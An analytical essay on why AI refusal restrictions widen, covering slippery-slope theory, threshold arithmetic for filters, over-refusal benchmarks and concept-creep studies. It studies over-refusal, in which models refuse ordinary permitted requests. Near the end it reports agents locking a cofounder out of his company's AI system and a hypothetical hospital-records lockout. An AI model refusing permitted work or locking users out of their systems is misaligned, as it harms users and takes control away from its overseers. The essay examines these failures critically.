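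People's liking for compromises may also make a wider restriction more likely. In an experiment that Volokh describes, half of the participants thought a mid-level camera was a better deal than a low-end one. When the experimenters added a high-end camera, people favoured the mid-level one over the low-end one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, once a mild rule is in place, a strict rule may look moderate because the extreme option is now a total ban.

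A restriction can also make a wider one more likely when staff mistakenly believe the first one worked. If nobody uses a model to make a biological weapon in the year after a filter goes live, staff may credit the filter, even though such attacks are so rare that there would probably have been none without it.

To detect any of these changes, we would need people's judgments of the same requests before and after a rule is introduced. If the rule were changing minds, people who knew about it would rate those requests as more harmful than they had before, and this would happen before the rule widened. If opinions stay the same while the rule widens, something else is responsible. Volokh expects a rule to be more likely to change minds when people have no strong opinion, trust the institution, and think the subject needs experts, though he calls these predictions unproven. The risks of biology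 research seem to meet these conditions fairly well, at least for people who trust AI companies.

### Steps too small to fight

Most people don't own a .50-caliber rifle or know anyone who does. If a legislator proposes to ban these rifles, and nobody expects the ban to affect public safety much, most people will tend not to care. The few who do care can then win, and may win a series of similar changes that add up to something most people would have opposed. Volokh quotes a mayor of Stockton, California, who supported a ban on assault rifles and said openly that gun control had to proceed one step at a time.

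Journalists are unlikely to cover the sixth step in a series of restrictions, which makes that step easier to take. Volokh suggests that a judge who finds four similar earlier rulings will probably accept the pattern quickly, but will look hard at a ruling that is very different from the rest. A reviewer who checks policy changes at an AI company may well do the same.

The evidence for this mechanism would be a series of small extensions, each getting less public notice than the last, that ends in a rule people would have resisted if the company had proposed it all at once. This is fairly easy to check by comparing the first and last versions of a policy and looking for announcements and complaints in between. A sudden block on a whole subject that causes an outcry doesn't fit. Volokh also acknowledges that people sometimes object more to many small changes than to one big one.

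### Who has power, and who seems to

If Congress legalises marijuana but not advertisements for it, a large industry will grow up that wants to advertise. It will have money, employees and the attention of legislators, and it will lobby to legalise the advertisements too. Similarly, a new government agency has staff and beneficiaries who would like it to grow.

A rule can also shrink the group that opposes the next one. In Volokh's example, half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half favour it by 75% to 25%. The ban loses, with 47.5% in favour. Then the legislature requires expensive safety training. Fewer people take up guns, and over time owners fall to 40% of voters. Neither group has changed its views, but support for the ban is now

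0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 75% = 53%.

An AI company's first filter might lead biologists to switch to another model, leaving fewer customers to complain about the second. The team that runs the filters might also grow and push for wider restrictions. If this were happening, we would see the customer base or the staff change before the restriction widened, and the proposal to widen it would often come from the enlarged team. A bigger team isn't much evidence by itself, because a company that expects more danger will probably hire more people anyway.

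Political momentum depends on how strong a movement seems. When the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure, in 1991, supporters said that the National Rifle Association had lost its hold on Congress. Volokh explains that legislators can only guess at a lobby's strength, so they lower their estimate after a defeat, and some become willing to vote against the lobby next time. A cause that seems to be winning also attracts activists and donors. Momentum can help people who want a restriction lifted, too, as when New York's repeal of its state prohibition law in 1923 greatly encouraged opponents of national Prohibition.

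If momentum were the cause, then in the months after a company gave in to a campaign, the same campaigners would return with larger demands, others would join them, and managers would talk more about the pressure than about the risk. The company's customers and its view of the danger might not have changed.

### Slopes that run through reasons

Volokh's cost, power and momentum slopes could operate even if nobody explained a decision, but Rizzo and Whitman study slopes that operate through the explanations. In their account, people use rules to make decisions and theories to choose rules. Theories are general views about what matters and how the world works, and they fit within a "research program", the broad assumptions that a profession or community shares.

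In one example, a student asks to take a missed exam later, and the professor replies that the rule requires a doctor's note. The student says that a great-aunt has died and that the rule should make room for good reasons. If the professor agrees, the next student can use the same argument, perhaps for a sick dog. The professor may have meant to help only one student, but accepting the argument makes the next request harder to refuse.

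How far a rule is likely to spread depends partly on the reason given for it. Suppose two companies refuse to explain how to grow anthrax. One company's reason is that the answer could help someone kill thousands of people, and the other's is that someone might misuse the answer. The second reason also applies to questions about kitchen knives, so a manager who wants a rule about knives can point out that the company has already accepted that reason. Even the narrower reason may not stop the rule from spreading. Volokh warns that later judges may find the main point of a precedent persuasive and its limits arbitrary, and keep only the main point.

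If the reasons for one restriction lead a company to adopt a wider one, its explanation for the wider rule should repeat its explanation for the earlier one. Words such as "mass-casualty" or "serious" may disappear from the company's explanations before the rule changes. An entirely new justification for the wider rule would be evidence that the earlier reasons didn't lead to it.

The first decision can also make a new argument usable. Rizzo and Whitman imagine a country that adopts publicly funded health care. Taxpayers now pay for other people's risky habits, so the argument that unhealthy food costs everyone money becomes more persuasive. They cite California's motorcycle helmet law, which legislators adopted partly to save public money, since fewer than half of the injured riders in hospital had private insurance. Similarly, a company that begins to check conversations for weapons work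 may find it harder to argue that it can't be expected to notice fraud.

Precedent can also widen a restriction through a series of small comparisons. Rizzo and Whitman put cases on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 most clearly calls for some action and 0 most clearly doesn't, and treat two cases as similar if they are less than 0.1 apart. If the action is a refusal, a reviewer who refuses a question at 0.95 will also refuse one at 0.90, then one at 0.85, and after seventeen such steps will be refusing a question at 0.10. A reviewer who starts by answering harmless questions and works up the scale will end up answering dangerous ones. Reviewers who see the dangerous questions first should therefore refuse more of the middling ones, which experimenters can test.

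Two reviewers can produce a slide that neither would have produced alone. Rizzo and Whitman quote the legal philosopher Wibren van der Burg's example of two judges who draw the line in different places but accept each other's rulings. Suppose one reviewer thinks growing viruses is dangerous but school microbiology is fine, while a second thinks the two are alike and both fine. If the first blocks questions about growing viruses, the second will respect that decision and, to be consistent, block questions about school microbiology too.

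Sometimes each decision appeals to the person making it but harms everyone else. Rizzo and Whitman describe judges who bend a rule out of compassion. Each exception makes the next less embarrassing, until most judges think the system as a whole has become too lenient. A reviewer who blocks a doubtful question immediately feels less afraid of blame, while the harm is spread among users. If the same process occurred among reviewers, we would expect many of them to say the policy had become too strict, yet keep blocking doubtful questions.

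Rizzo and Whitman expect slippery slopes to be more likely when decision-makers hold different theories, when the accepted theory is vague, when it is clear but hard to apply, and when the shared assumptions permit almost any new theory. The difficulty of applying a clear theory may matter most for AI refusals. A company can define the harm precisely, as an answer that makes someone significantly more able to build a weapon, and still be unable to tell whether a particular answer does so. Reviewers will then tend to rely on their earlier decisions. A fixed cut-off can stop them from stretching the rule case by case, but people may then dispute the cut-off itself. If a classifier blocks everything that scores above 70, someone will ask why an answer that scores 69 should be treated differently.

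### Telling a mechanism from a coincidence

Volokh wanted to include case studies of narrow laws that were followed by broader ones, but left them out because it is usually very hard to tell whether the first law caused the second. Gun confiscation followed gun registration in England, New York City and Australia, for example. Registration probably made confiscation easier, but Volokh grants that nobody can be sure it was a cause.

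The same problem arises when a company widens a filter as it releases a more capable model. As with the identity cards, the best evidence would come from a comparison, here of two companies with equally capable models, only one of which already had a filter. If costs matter, we would expect the company with the existing filter to widen its restrictions sooner or further.

A first restriction can also make a second less likely. Volokh notes that gun registration might rally gun owners, or might prove so useless or intrusive that some supporters lose faith in gun control. A company whose first filter blocks schoolwork may likewise have to make the next one narrower because teachers and researchers complain.

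## How refusals can be too broad from the start

A company's first filter on its models can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. If missing a harmful request could help someone start an epidemic and a wrong block only annoys a student, the company has good reason to accept many wrong blocks. Its model may also learn to refuse more than anyone intended.

### When a wrong block is worth it

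Suppose a classifier estimates the probability p that a request is harmful. Let c1 be the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless request, and c2 the cost of a miss, which means letting a harmful request through. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c1. Answering is a mistake only if the request is harmful, so its expected cost is p × c2. The company should block when answering would cost more:

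p × c2 > (1 − p) × c1.

Adding p × c1 to both sides gives p × (c1 + c2) > c1, so the company should block when

p > c1 / (c1 + c2).

If blocking a harmless request is as bad as answering a harmful one, the company should block any request that is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If answering a harmful request is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, that threshold falls to 1/10,001, or about 0.01%. The company should then block a request that is 99.98% likely to be harmless, because its 0.02% chance of being harmful is above the threshold.

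The ratio of 10,000 already accounts for most misses leading to no harm, because c2 is an average over all misses. Few people who ask a dangerous question would go on to hurt anyone, and some could find the answer elsewhere. If an attack would be ten billion times as bad as a wrong block, and one miss in a million leads to an attack, then a miss is on average 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block. Nobody knows well how bad an attack would be or how often a miss would lead to one. A company that overestimates c2 by a factor of ten will set its threshold at about a tenth of what it should be.

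The company also doesn't bear all of these losses. A student who gets no answer loses more than the company does, unless the student cancels a subscription or complains in public. If the company counts only a tenth of the student's loss, its threshold for refusing drops to about a tenth of what it should be. But most victims of an attack would have no connection to the company, so it may undercount their losses too, and the formula alone doesn't show whether a self-interested company would refuse too much or too little. Fear of blame probably pushes companies towards refusing, while competition for customers pushes them towards answering.

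A fallback reduces the harm of wrongly flagging a request. If a flagged student gets a slightly weaker answer from another model instead of a refusal, that harm, c1, might fall to a tenth of its former value. The threshold for flagging would then fall from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100,000, so a company that introduces a fallback could reasonably flag more harmless requests than before.

### Rare harms among many harmless requests

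Say that of a million requests, 10 are harmful. A filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then stops

0.99 × 10 = 9.9 harmful requests

and blocks

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 harmless ones.

If about 10 of every million requests are harmful, and a filter correctly classifies 99% of both harmful and harmless requests, about 999 of every 1,000 requests it blocks will be harmless. Harmless requests are so much more common that even a low error rate annoys many users. If engineers cut the rate of wrong flags to 0.1%, the filter would still block about 1,000 harmless requests per million to stop about 10 harmful ones.

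Whether the company should run the filter depends on how much worse a miss is than a wrong block. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad, stopping 9.9 harmful requests does as much good as avoiding 99,000 wrong blocks, so the company should run the filter and accept the 10,000 wrong blocks it causes. If a miss is only 1,000 times as bad, the filter does roughly as much harm as good.

The same arithmetic can justify blocking a whole subject. Suppose 20,000 of the million requests are about biology, including all 10 harmful ones. The company can recognise a biology question but can't yet tell dangerous biology from the ordinary kind. Each biology question then has a 10 in 20,000 chance of being harmful, or 0.0005. That is five times the threshold of 0.0001, so the company should block all of them, including the one about mitochondria.

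Later the company builds a finer filter, which picks out 1,000 suspicious questions that include 9 of the 10 harmful ones. The chance of harm among the other 19,000 is 1 in 19,000, or about 0.00005, which is below the threshold, so the company can answer them. The restriction now covers 1,000 questions instead of 20,000, although the company's view of the danger hasn't changed. Anthropic's account of Fable 5's launch, which describes a deliberate safety margin followed by a narrower filter, fits this pattern.

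This is the best case for the overbreadth view, but someone can use the formula to excuse almost any block by choosing a large enough c2. If a miss is a million times as bad as a wrong block, the threshold is one in a million. In the example, one request in 100,000 is harmful, which is above that threshold, so by the formula the company should stop answering questions altogether. That conclusion is absurd partly because c1 isn't constant. One blocked question wastes a few minutes of a student's time, but a model that refuses everything is worthless, and a block that delays a vaccine researcher could lead to deaths. A company that uses one average c1 will block too many of the people whom a wrong block harms most.

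### How training teaches a model to refuse too much

Developers can also intend a narrow restriction and end up with a broad one. The journalist Arthur Holland Michel, quoted in Guillaud's *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l'IA »* (2026), writes that a chatbot will probably refuse a question statistically close to a forbidden one. This happens because of what the training examples leave out.

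In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest way to train a model to refuse, developers collect harmful requests and pair each with a refusal. Training makes that refusal more likely after that request, but nothing in the example marks which words made the request harmful. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as real customers. Only the fakery is harmful, but training can also link refusal to the harmless parts of the request, such as creating a video, endorsing a product, and the opening words "Can you help me".

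To limit the damage, developers usually mix in harmless requests paired with proper answers. Training then minimises

α × (error on harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless requests),

where the error is larger the less likely the model is to give the desired reply, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the refusals get.

Harmless training requests do the most to prevent overbroad refusals when they resemble the harmful ones. Suppose five harmful requests about burglary all mention filing cabinets, while the harmless requests are about recipes and holidays and never mention them. A model could get all of these examples right by refusing any request that mentions a filing cabinet. If developers add five harmless requests about filing cabinets, that shortcut fails, and the model has to rely on words such as "break into" and "steal".

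Xue and colleagues call the harmless cues that a model has learned to refuse "refusal triggers". To isolate them, they had GPT-4o rewrite harmful training requests to remove only the harmful part. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to get documents from the cabinet legally and securely. They then gave small models safety training on the original requests and tested the models on the rewritten ones.

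One of these models was an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which refused only 3.6% of the rewritten requests before the training. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them, but this isn't very informative because the training included no examples of answering. In a second run, harmless examples carried more weight than harmful ones (α = 0.2), and the model still refused 71%. GPT-4o also paraphrased the requests so loosely that details such as the filing cabinet disappeared. The Llama model refused 45% of these paraphrases, up from 2% before the training.

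Xue and colleagues also compared how a version of Llama 2 that they had trained only on refusals represented different questions internally. The ordinary questions it refused were, on average, closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This fits their explanation, though it's only a correlation.

Their remedy was to use the rewritten requests as the harmless training examples. The comparison was with Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. For the uncensored Llama 3, Xue and colleagues report these results:

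| Share of requests | Before safety training | With Alpaca | With rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Hard borderline requests refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The remedy used only 248 examples, compared with about 22,000 from Alpaca, and it prevented most of the unnecessary refusals of general questions and nearly all of those in maths. But the model also answered more harmful requests, and it still refused most of the hard borderline requests. In Xue and colleagues' figures for supervised fine-tuning, refusals ended at or above their starting level on every test, although they write that the method brings refusals below that level.

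Resemblance to harmful requests can't be the whole explanation. Xue and colleagues point out that words such as "inject" and "drop" are ordinary in database work and alarming elsewhere, but that doesn't explain why a model refuses 96% of school maths problems, which have almost nothing in common with burglary. This model seems to have learned something closer to refusing regardless of the request.

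Their reinforcement learning experiment supports the trigger explanation better. The model tried replies and received rewards from an automatic check for harmful content. With Alpaca as the harmless data, it refused no maths problems and only 7% of general questions, but 98% of the hard borderline requests. The unnecessary refusals were mostly near the boundary, where harmless requests look most like harmful ones. Rewritten requests reduced the 98% to 57%.

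The models were small by current standards, and the study counted any reply containing phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" as a refusal, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages. The same training run produced both the wanted and the unwanted refusals, so the unwanted ones can be explained without any gradual broadening of the restrictions.

Naming a group of people can also trigger a refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. When a user wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage, Llama-3-8B declined to reply because the reply might seem discriminatory. Its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, refused 16% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people in a hate-speech test, compared with 9% of the harmless prompts overall.

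Al Hasan and Biswas found weaker protection against attacks on disabled people. Airavata, a model for Indian users, did worst, producing harmful text for 9% of hostile prompts about mental disability. They suspect that safety training data contain many hateful examples about prominent racial and religious groups but few about disability, though they couldn't check this. If they are right, this imbalance makes a model refuse too much about one group and too little about another.

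### Measuring over-refusal

XSTest, a test for overbroad refusal that Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar form. A model should answer the safe prompt in each pair and refuse the unsafe one. When asked how to kill a Python process, Llama 2 declined to help harm "any living being, including a Python process".

People wrote the XSTest prompts by hand, which kept the test small. Cui and colleagues generated the prompts for OR-Bench automatically in 2024. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless prompts that look risky, in ten categories that models often refuse, and a smaller set chosen to be hard even for strong models. It also includes toxic prompts, since a model could otherwise get a perfect score by answering everything.

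Al Hasan and Biswas ran both tests and had another model, Llama-3.3-70B, grade the answers. Some of their results were:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | Harmless prompts refused, OR-Bench | Toxic prompts answered harmfully, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.8% | 10.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
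| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 1.6% | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata does well on XSTest and very badly on OR-Bench, so a company could make the same model look careful or careless by choosing the benchmark. The choice of grader matters less for over-refusal, apparently because graders recognise refusals much more consistently than harm. When a second model from a different family graded the same answers, the correlation between the two sets of over-refusal rates was 0.99, compared with only 0.36 for harmful answers. One grader judged that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 0.11% of the toxic prompts in the hate speech test, while the other put the figure at 1.12%.

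Al Hasan and Biswas report almost no relationship between how often a model answers toxic prompts and how often it refuses harmless ones. The correlation across the 21 models was −0.03, and they conclude that a model's refusal rate is essentially no guide to how vulnerable it is to harmful requests. If caution always made models refuse harmless prompts, the models that answered the fewest toxic prompts would have refused harmless ones most often.

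That conclusion depends heavily on Airavata, which refuses many harmless prompts and also answers many toxic ones. Without it, the published OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.4, so models that refuse more harmless prompts tend to answer fewer toxic ones. With 20 models, a correlation of that size could still be due to chance. The exceptions are better evidence than the correlation. Qwen-2.5-72B refused almost no harmless prompts and gave no harmful answers to the toxic ones, which shows that developers can get both rates very low, at least on plain requests like these.

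Caution and over-refusal seem to rise together when developers adjust a single training method. Xue and colleagues found that replacing closely matched harmless training examples with loose paraphrases cut harmful answers from 8% to 4% but raised refusals of general questions from 21% to 60%. Pushing for more safety with the same data will probably increase over-refusal, but better data can reduce both harmful answers and over-refusal.

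Al Hasan and Biswas also argue that refusal habits persist within a family of models because each developer's training goals persist. The evidence for this is weak. They compare Llama-2-7B, which refused 6.6% of harmless prompts in the hate speech test, with Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 8.6%, but Llama-3-8B, released between the two, refused 17%. On OR-Bench, the refusal rate fell by two thirds from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, so a developer can apparently change these habits within one generation.

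The newest models in this audit date from about the start of 2025, and none is a closed commercial model. Pattison, Manuali, Lazar and colleagues tested more recent models in *Blind Refusal* (results summarised in MINT Research's *Evaluations of Model Judgment and Safety*, 2026). They wrote 1,290 cases in which a user wants help evading a rule, and varied whether the rule deserved to be obeyed. For example, some rules were unjust or absurd, or came from someone with no right to make them.

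The 18 model configurations still refused 75% of the time when the rule had lost its authority. In 57% of those refusals, the model discussed why the rule lacked authority but declined to help anyway. Such a model seems to notice that the rule lacks authority without acting on it, which is a different failure from reacting to the word "kill".

Variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 helped in only about 8% to 11% of these cases. Grok-4 helped more often, but it also helped with a third of the control requests, so it was less discriminating. These results suggest that some recent commercial models still refuse whole types of request regardless of the details of the case. They don't measure over-refusal exactly, because a company might want its models to stay out of disputes about rules.

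### Does resistance to misuse make models overreact?

Over-refusal usually leaves a user without an answer. In November 2026, Simeon Campos argued that strong safeguards can also make models act against their users. A group of AI agents had just locked Campos's cofounder out of the company's own AI system. The lockout lasted more than 24 hours, according to *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026).

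Campos, writing as simeon_c (2026), makes the argument in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I'm afraid I can't do that” Incident*. Developers train models to withstand determined and sophisticated attempts to get help with weapons or hacking, and no human is nearly as hard to persuade. Campos thinks resistance this strong can't stay confined to the forbidden act and leaves "local traumas" that make a model suspicious and hostile whenever a task comes close to a forbidden subject. He therefore describes a trade-off between preventing misuse by people and preventing misbehaviour by the model.

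The first half of this argument has some support. Xue and colleagues showed that training on harmful requests makes models refuse similar harmless ones. But their models only declined to answer, and nothing in the study suggests that a model would go on to lock anyone out. The argument therefore relies on the incident for the step from refusal to sabotage.

One incident is only limited evidence for Campos's theory. If someone gave the theory a 20% chance of being right, and thought such a lockout three times as likely if it was right as if it was wrong, the lockout should raise their estimate to 43%. If they thought a lockout equally likely either way, their estimate shouldn't change. Other explanations are possible, such as an agent misreading an instruction or copying another agent's mistake. Campos had long expected safeguards to cause this kind of trouble, which counts a little in the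 theory's favour, but he took two days to connect the incident with them.

Campos also notes that incidents have clustered around cybersecurity work. The theory predicts this, but agents doing security work also have more opportunity to lock people out, because they have passwords and control over accounts. Even a hostile agent would not have that power while helping with a recipe website.

Campos proposes an experiment that could settle some of this. Researchers would write a series of tasks ranging from security work to unrelated subjects, and measure how often a model acts against its user in each. He predicts a steep rise near the forbidden subject. For a fair test, the model would need the same powers in every task. Researchers would also need to compare models with and without the safeguards, as another of his proposed experiments would do, because security work might provoke drastic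 action even from a model without refusal training.

Campos's practical advice goes further than his evidence. His best guess is that companies should remove most cybersecurity safeguards, keep the separate classifiers for biological risk, and remove the biological safeguards trained into the model. He would find the case for removing the trained-in cyber safeguards obvious if closed commercial models were used in more than half of recent serious attacks. But that share would leave out any attacks the safeguards prevented. If 60 of 100 attacks used such models, the safeguards might have stopped 500 more or none. Campos also says that the decision needs careful experiments first and that the best policy probably lies between the extremes.

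In the post about destructive refusals, hadad accepts that models must refuse some requests and objects only to how some of them do it. hadad argues that the model should only stop and notify the user, leaving any further action to the company. Otherwise, an attacker could plant a file that makes an innocent user look dangerous and let the agent do the damage. In the post's hypothetical example, an agent mistakes routine maintenance for an attack and locks a hospital's medical records during critical procedures.

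A refusal that also locks the user's systems greatly increases c1, the harm from a wrong block. If a miss does 10,000 units of harm and a wrong block does 1, the company should block a request when the probability that it is harmful reaches about 0.0001. If a wrong block does 1,000 units of harm because of the lock, the threshold rises to 1,000/11,000, or about 0.09. A filter tuned for polite refusals would then be far too sensitive. The simplest correction is probably to remove the agent's power to lock anything, which lowers c1 again without changing the filter.

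### Why a restriction would widen later

A company that uses the threshold to set its restrictions should change them only when something in the calculation changes. If a new model can do ten times as much harm, c2 rises tenfold and the threshold falls to about a tenth of what it was. The company will then block more, even if its earlier restriction did nothing to cause the increase.

The calculation doesn't explain why a restriction would widen while the model's abilities, the filter and users' requests stay the same, or why a company would extend a restriction to a subject where a miss would do little harm. Overgeneralisation in training can make a model refuse too much at release, but it doesn't explain why the next model would refuse more either, unless the developers add more refusals to the training data or drop some of the harmless examples.

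An earlier restriction may also change the numbers in the calculation. If biologists leave after the first block, the company hears fewer complaints and may set c1 too low. The estimated chance of harm also depends on which requests reviewers label harmful. If they begin to include milder ones, and label 100 of the 20,000 biology questions harmful instead of 10, the estimate rises from 0.0005 to 0.005, even though users are asking the same questions. If the company still assigns each of those requests the old c2, it will then block more than it should.

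## Whether people's standards of harm widen over time

A reviewer may start labelling milder requests as harmful even if the company never changes its rule. This differs from Volokh's attitude-altering slopes, which begin with a new rule. Sceptics doubt that such drift happens much, because people who can tell two cases apart today should still be able to do so next year. Psychologists have tested this, and drift seems to depend on what else the judges see and whether anyone corrects them.

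### When clear cases become rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 coloured dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colours ran from very purple to very blue. For some students, 50% of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the others, that share fell in steps to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group called some colours blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's judgments had hardly changed.

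The researchers then tried to prevent the shift. They told one group of students beforehand that blue dots would become less common, but the shift still happened. Asking others to judge each colour the same way throughout didn't help either. The estimated shift was slightly larger than without the request. Offering $10 to the five most consistent students made the shift smaller but didn't remove it. When the researchers instead made blue dots more common, students called fewer of the ambiguous ones blue.

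People also broadened their judgments of what was threatening or unethical when clear examples became rare. In a study of 48 students, the half for whom threatening faces became rare began to see milder faces as threats. In another, 84 students played members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 proposals. For half of them, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching, tell them it relieves itching, and record their reactions. The students who saw fewer unethical proposals rejected more of the ambiguous ones at the end than at the start, while the other half kept to their original standard. This task comes closest to a reviewer's job, since the students read short texts, judged whether they were acceptable, and could take as long as they liked.

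Some standards ought to move. Levari and colleagues point out that a shopper should accept speckled bananas when yellow ones are scarce, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. A reviewer who has to guess whether a request is dangerous should, if anything, become more lenient as dangerous requests become rarer. Suppose 20% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones mention a particular toxin. If half of all requests are dangerous, a request that mentions the toxin is 80% likely to be dangerous. If only 10% are, the probability falls to

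(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 31%.

The students' standard should have stayed the same, because they weren't guessing at hidden intentions. But a reviewer whose standard shifted as theirs did would be moving it in the wrong direction.

### What correction does to the effect

After the 2018 experiments, one of the researchers said that nobody yet knew how to prevent the effect, according to Neuroscience News' *The Problem with Solving Problems*. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) found a partial answer in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They repeated the colour task online, reducing the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%, and each person did it both with and without feedback on whether each answer was right. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue when they had no feedback, as before, but fewer when they had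 it.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice that they are answering "no" more often and compensate by answering "yes" to doubtful cases. With feedback, they notice that more of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious about answering "yes". That caution can cause mistakes too, as in an earlier simulation of airport baggage screening, where people missed guns and knives much more often when these became rare.

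The researchers got similar results with a range of bumpy and rounded shapes. In that experiment, people who did the round with feedback first showed no widening when the feedback stopped, so training may have some lasting effect. But in the colour experiment, the widening appeared whichever round came first.

Feedback keeps judges to the standard of whoever gives it. In these experiments, the researchers had decided where blue began. In moderation, the supervisor's standard may be drifting too. Users complain when a model wrongly refuses them but rarely when it tells them something it shouldn't, so a team that relied only on their complaints would probably end up letting too much through.

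The effect also depends on the range of cases people see. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, describe a 2022 study in which the effect shrank or vanished when Levari extended the range of the rare category so that ambiguous cases kept their relative position. This fits the theory that people judge a case partly by where it falls between the most extreme cases they have seen, and partly by how it ranks among the rest. If the theory is right, a reviewer who occasionally sees a very dangerous request should be less likely to mistake a mild request for a dangerous one.

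The colour result has held up well. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports two more successful replications and finds that the mix of colours also affected how similar the colours looked to people who weren't sorting them into categories. But the effect may not be universal. Albrecht and Spektor cite studies in which the prevalence of thin bodies changed young women's judgments of body size but not young men's. The study of men found a shift when the prevalence of muscular bodies changed, so men may be less of an exception than Albrecht and Spektor suggest. A researcher is now seeking collaborators for a new replication through *Prevalence-induced concept change*, a page run by FORRT, a group that promotes reproducible research.

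Albrecht and Spektor also tested whether a machine would behave like the students. They trained a very small neural network to sort numbers into high and low, and made high numbers rare halfway through training. On a test set with few high numbers, the network recognised only 61% of the high numbers and almost never called a low number high. Its training labels followed a fixed rule, so it was in roughly the same position as people who get feedback. Such a small network is weak evidence about modern classifiers, but it suggests that a classifier won't widen its standard merely because harmful requests have become rare, and that any drift would have to come from the labels people give it.

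### How one borderline decision affects the next

Standards can also shift when the mix of cases stays the same. Anderson et al. (2025), in *And the next thing you know*, note that there has been little experimental research on slippery slope thinking. Much of it comes from Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*. They found that the more similar the two ends of a slope were, the more likely people were to put both in the same category, and the stronger people judged the argument to be.

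An earlier experiment by Corner and colleagues, from 2006, shows the process at its simplest. They told students about a fictional Finnish scheme that protected land with "an unusually high number" of large animal species. The students learned that areas with 224 and 259 species had qualified, and that areas with 114 and 149 had not. Half of them then learned that an area with 194 species had qualified, and the other half that an area with 218 had. All the students then had to decide whether an area with 179 qualified.

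Of the 15 students who heard about the area with 194 species, 11 said the new area should qualify. None of the 15 who heard about the area with 218 species said so. The difference makes sense if people go by the nearest precedent, because the new area's count of 179 is closer to 194 than to 149, but closer to 149 than to 218.

Another 30 students instead read a slippery slope argument, which warned that protecting the area with 194 species, or the one with 218, would lead to protection for the area with 179. They found the warning more convincing when it started from 194, giving it an average rating of 4, compared with 2.6 when it started from 218. So they found the argument more convincing in roughly the situation where other students did widen their standard for protection.

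For AI refusals, this suggests that a rule against plainly dangerous requests does little by itself to widen the category. A request for help growing anthrax for an attack is far from a question about mitochondria, just as 218 is far from 179. Decisions near the boundary, such as a first refusal to explain how laboratories grow harmless viruses, deserve more attention.

The experiment covers only one step, though. The only purpose the students could consult was protecting animals, and the phrase "unusually high" gave them little other guidance. A reviewer who knows that a rule exists to prevent mass deaths can ask whether an answer would help someone cause them, rather than rely on resemblance alone.

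### How words for harm widen

The meaning of a word can widen across a whole society over decades. In 2016, the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for this gradual widening in words connected with harm, such as abuse, trauma and prejudice. The legal scholar Danielle Citron's term "censorship creep" refers instead to speech restrictions that spread beyond their original targets.

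A word's meaning creeps vertically when it expands to milder cases, and horizontally when it expands to new kinds of case. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for intentional, repeated aggression by children against someone with less power. People later applied the word to single or unintentional acts, which is vertical creep, and to adults at work, shunning, and online messages, which is horizontal creep.

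The experiments by Levari and colleagues suggest one cause of vertical creep. If serious violence declines, people may start to see aggression in acts they used to overlook. But rarity can't easily explain horizontal creep, since online bullying is a new kind of behavior rather than a milder version of what happened in 1970s playgrounds. The experiments also tested people in a single laboratory session, which is weak evidence about forty years of changing language, during which activists, researchers and lawyers argued openly about what the words should mean.

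Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "safety" has crept in both directions when people apply it to AI. They start from safety science, the engineering field that deals with systems such as aircraft and power stations. In that field, a system is safe if it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and harm to health mostly means injury, death or severe psychological damage.

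They find horizontal creep in the addition of systemic injustice and existential risk (the danger that AI could cause human extinction or permanently wreck civilisation). For example, a discussion paper for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit counted bias and labour market disruption among the harms to consider when judging whether AI is safe. They find vertical creep in growing concern with moods and emotional wellbeing. Some researchers now want safety tests to cover offensive language, partly because of this concern.

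Fearnley and Habli decline to call the change progress or regress. They think a wider concept of safety encourages developers to consider more ways a system can hurt people, and to say exactly which harms they have dealt with. They also report complaints that the word is losing its meaning. John Tasioulas, who directs an AI ethics institute at Oxford, said that the declaration from the 2023 summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

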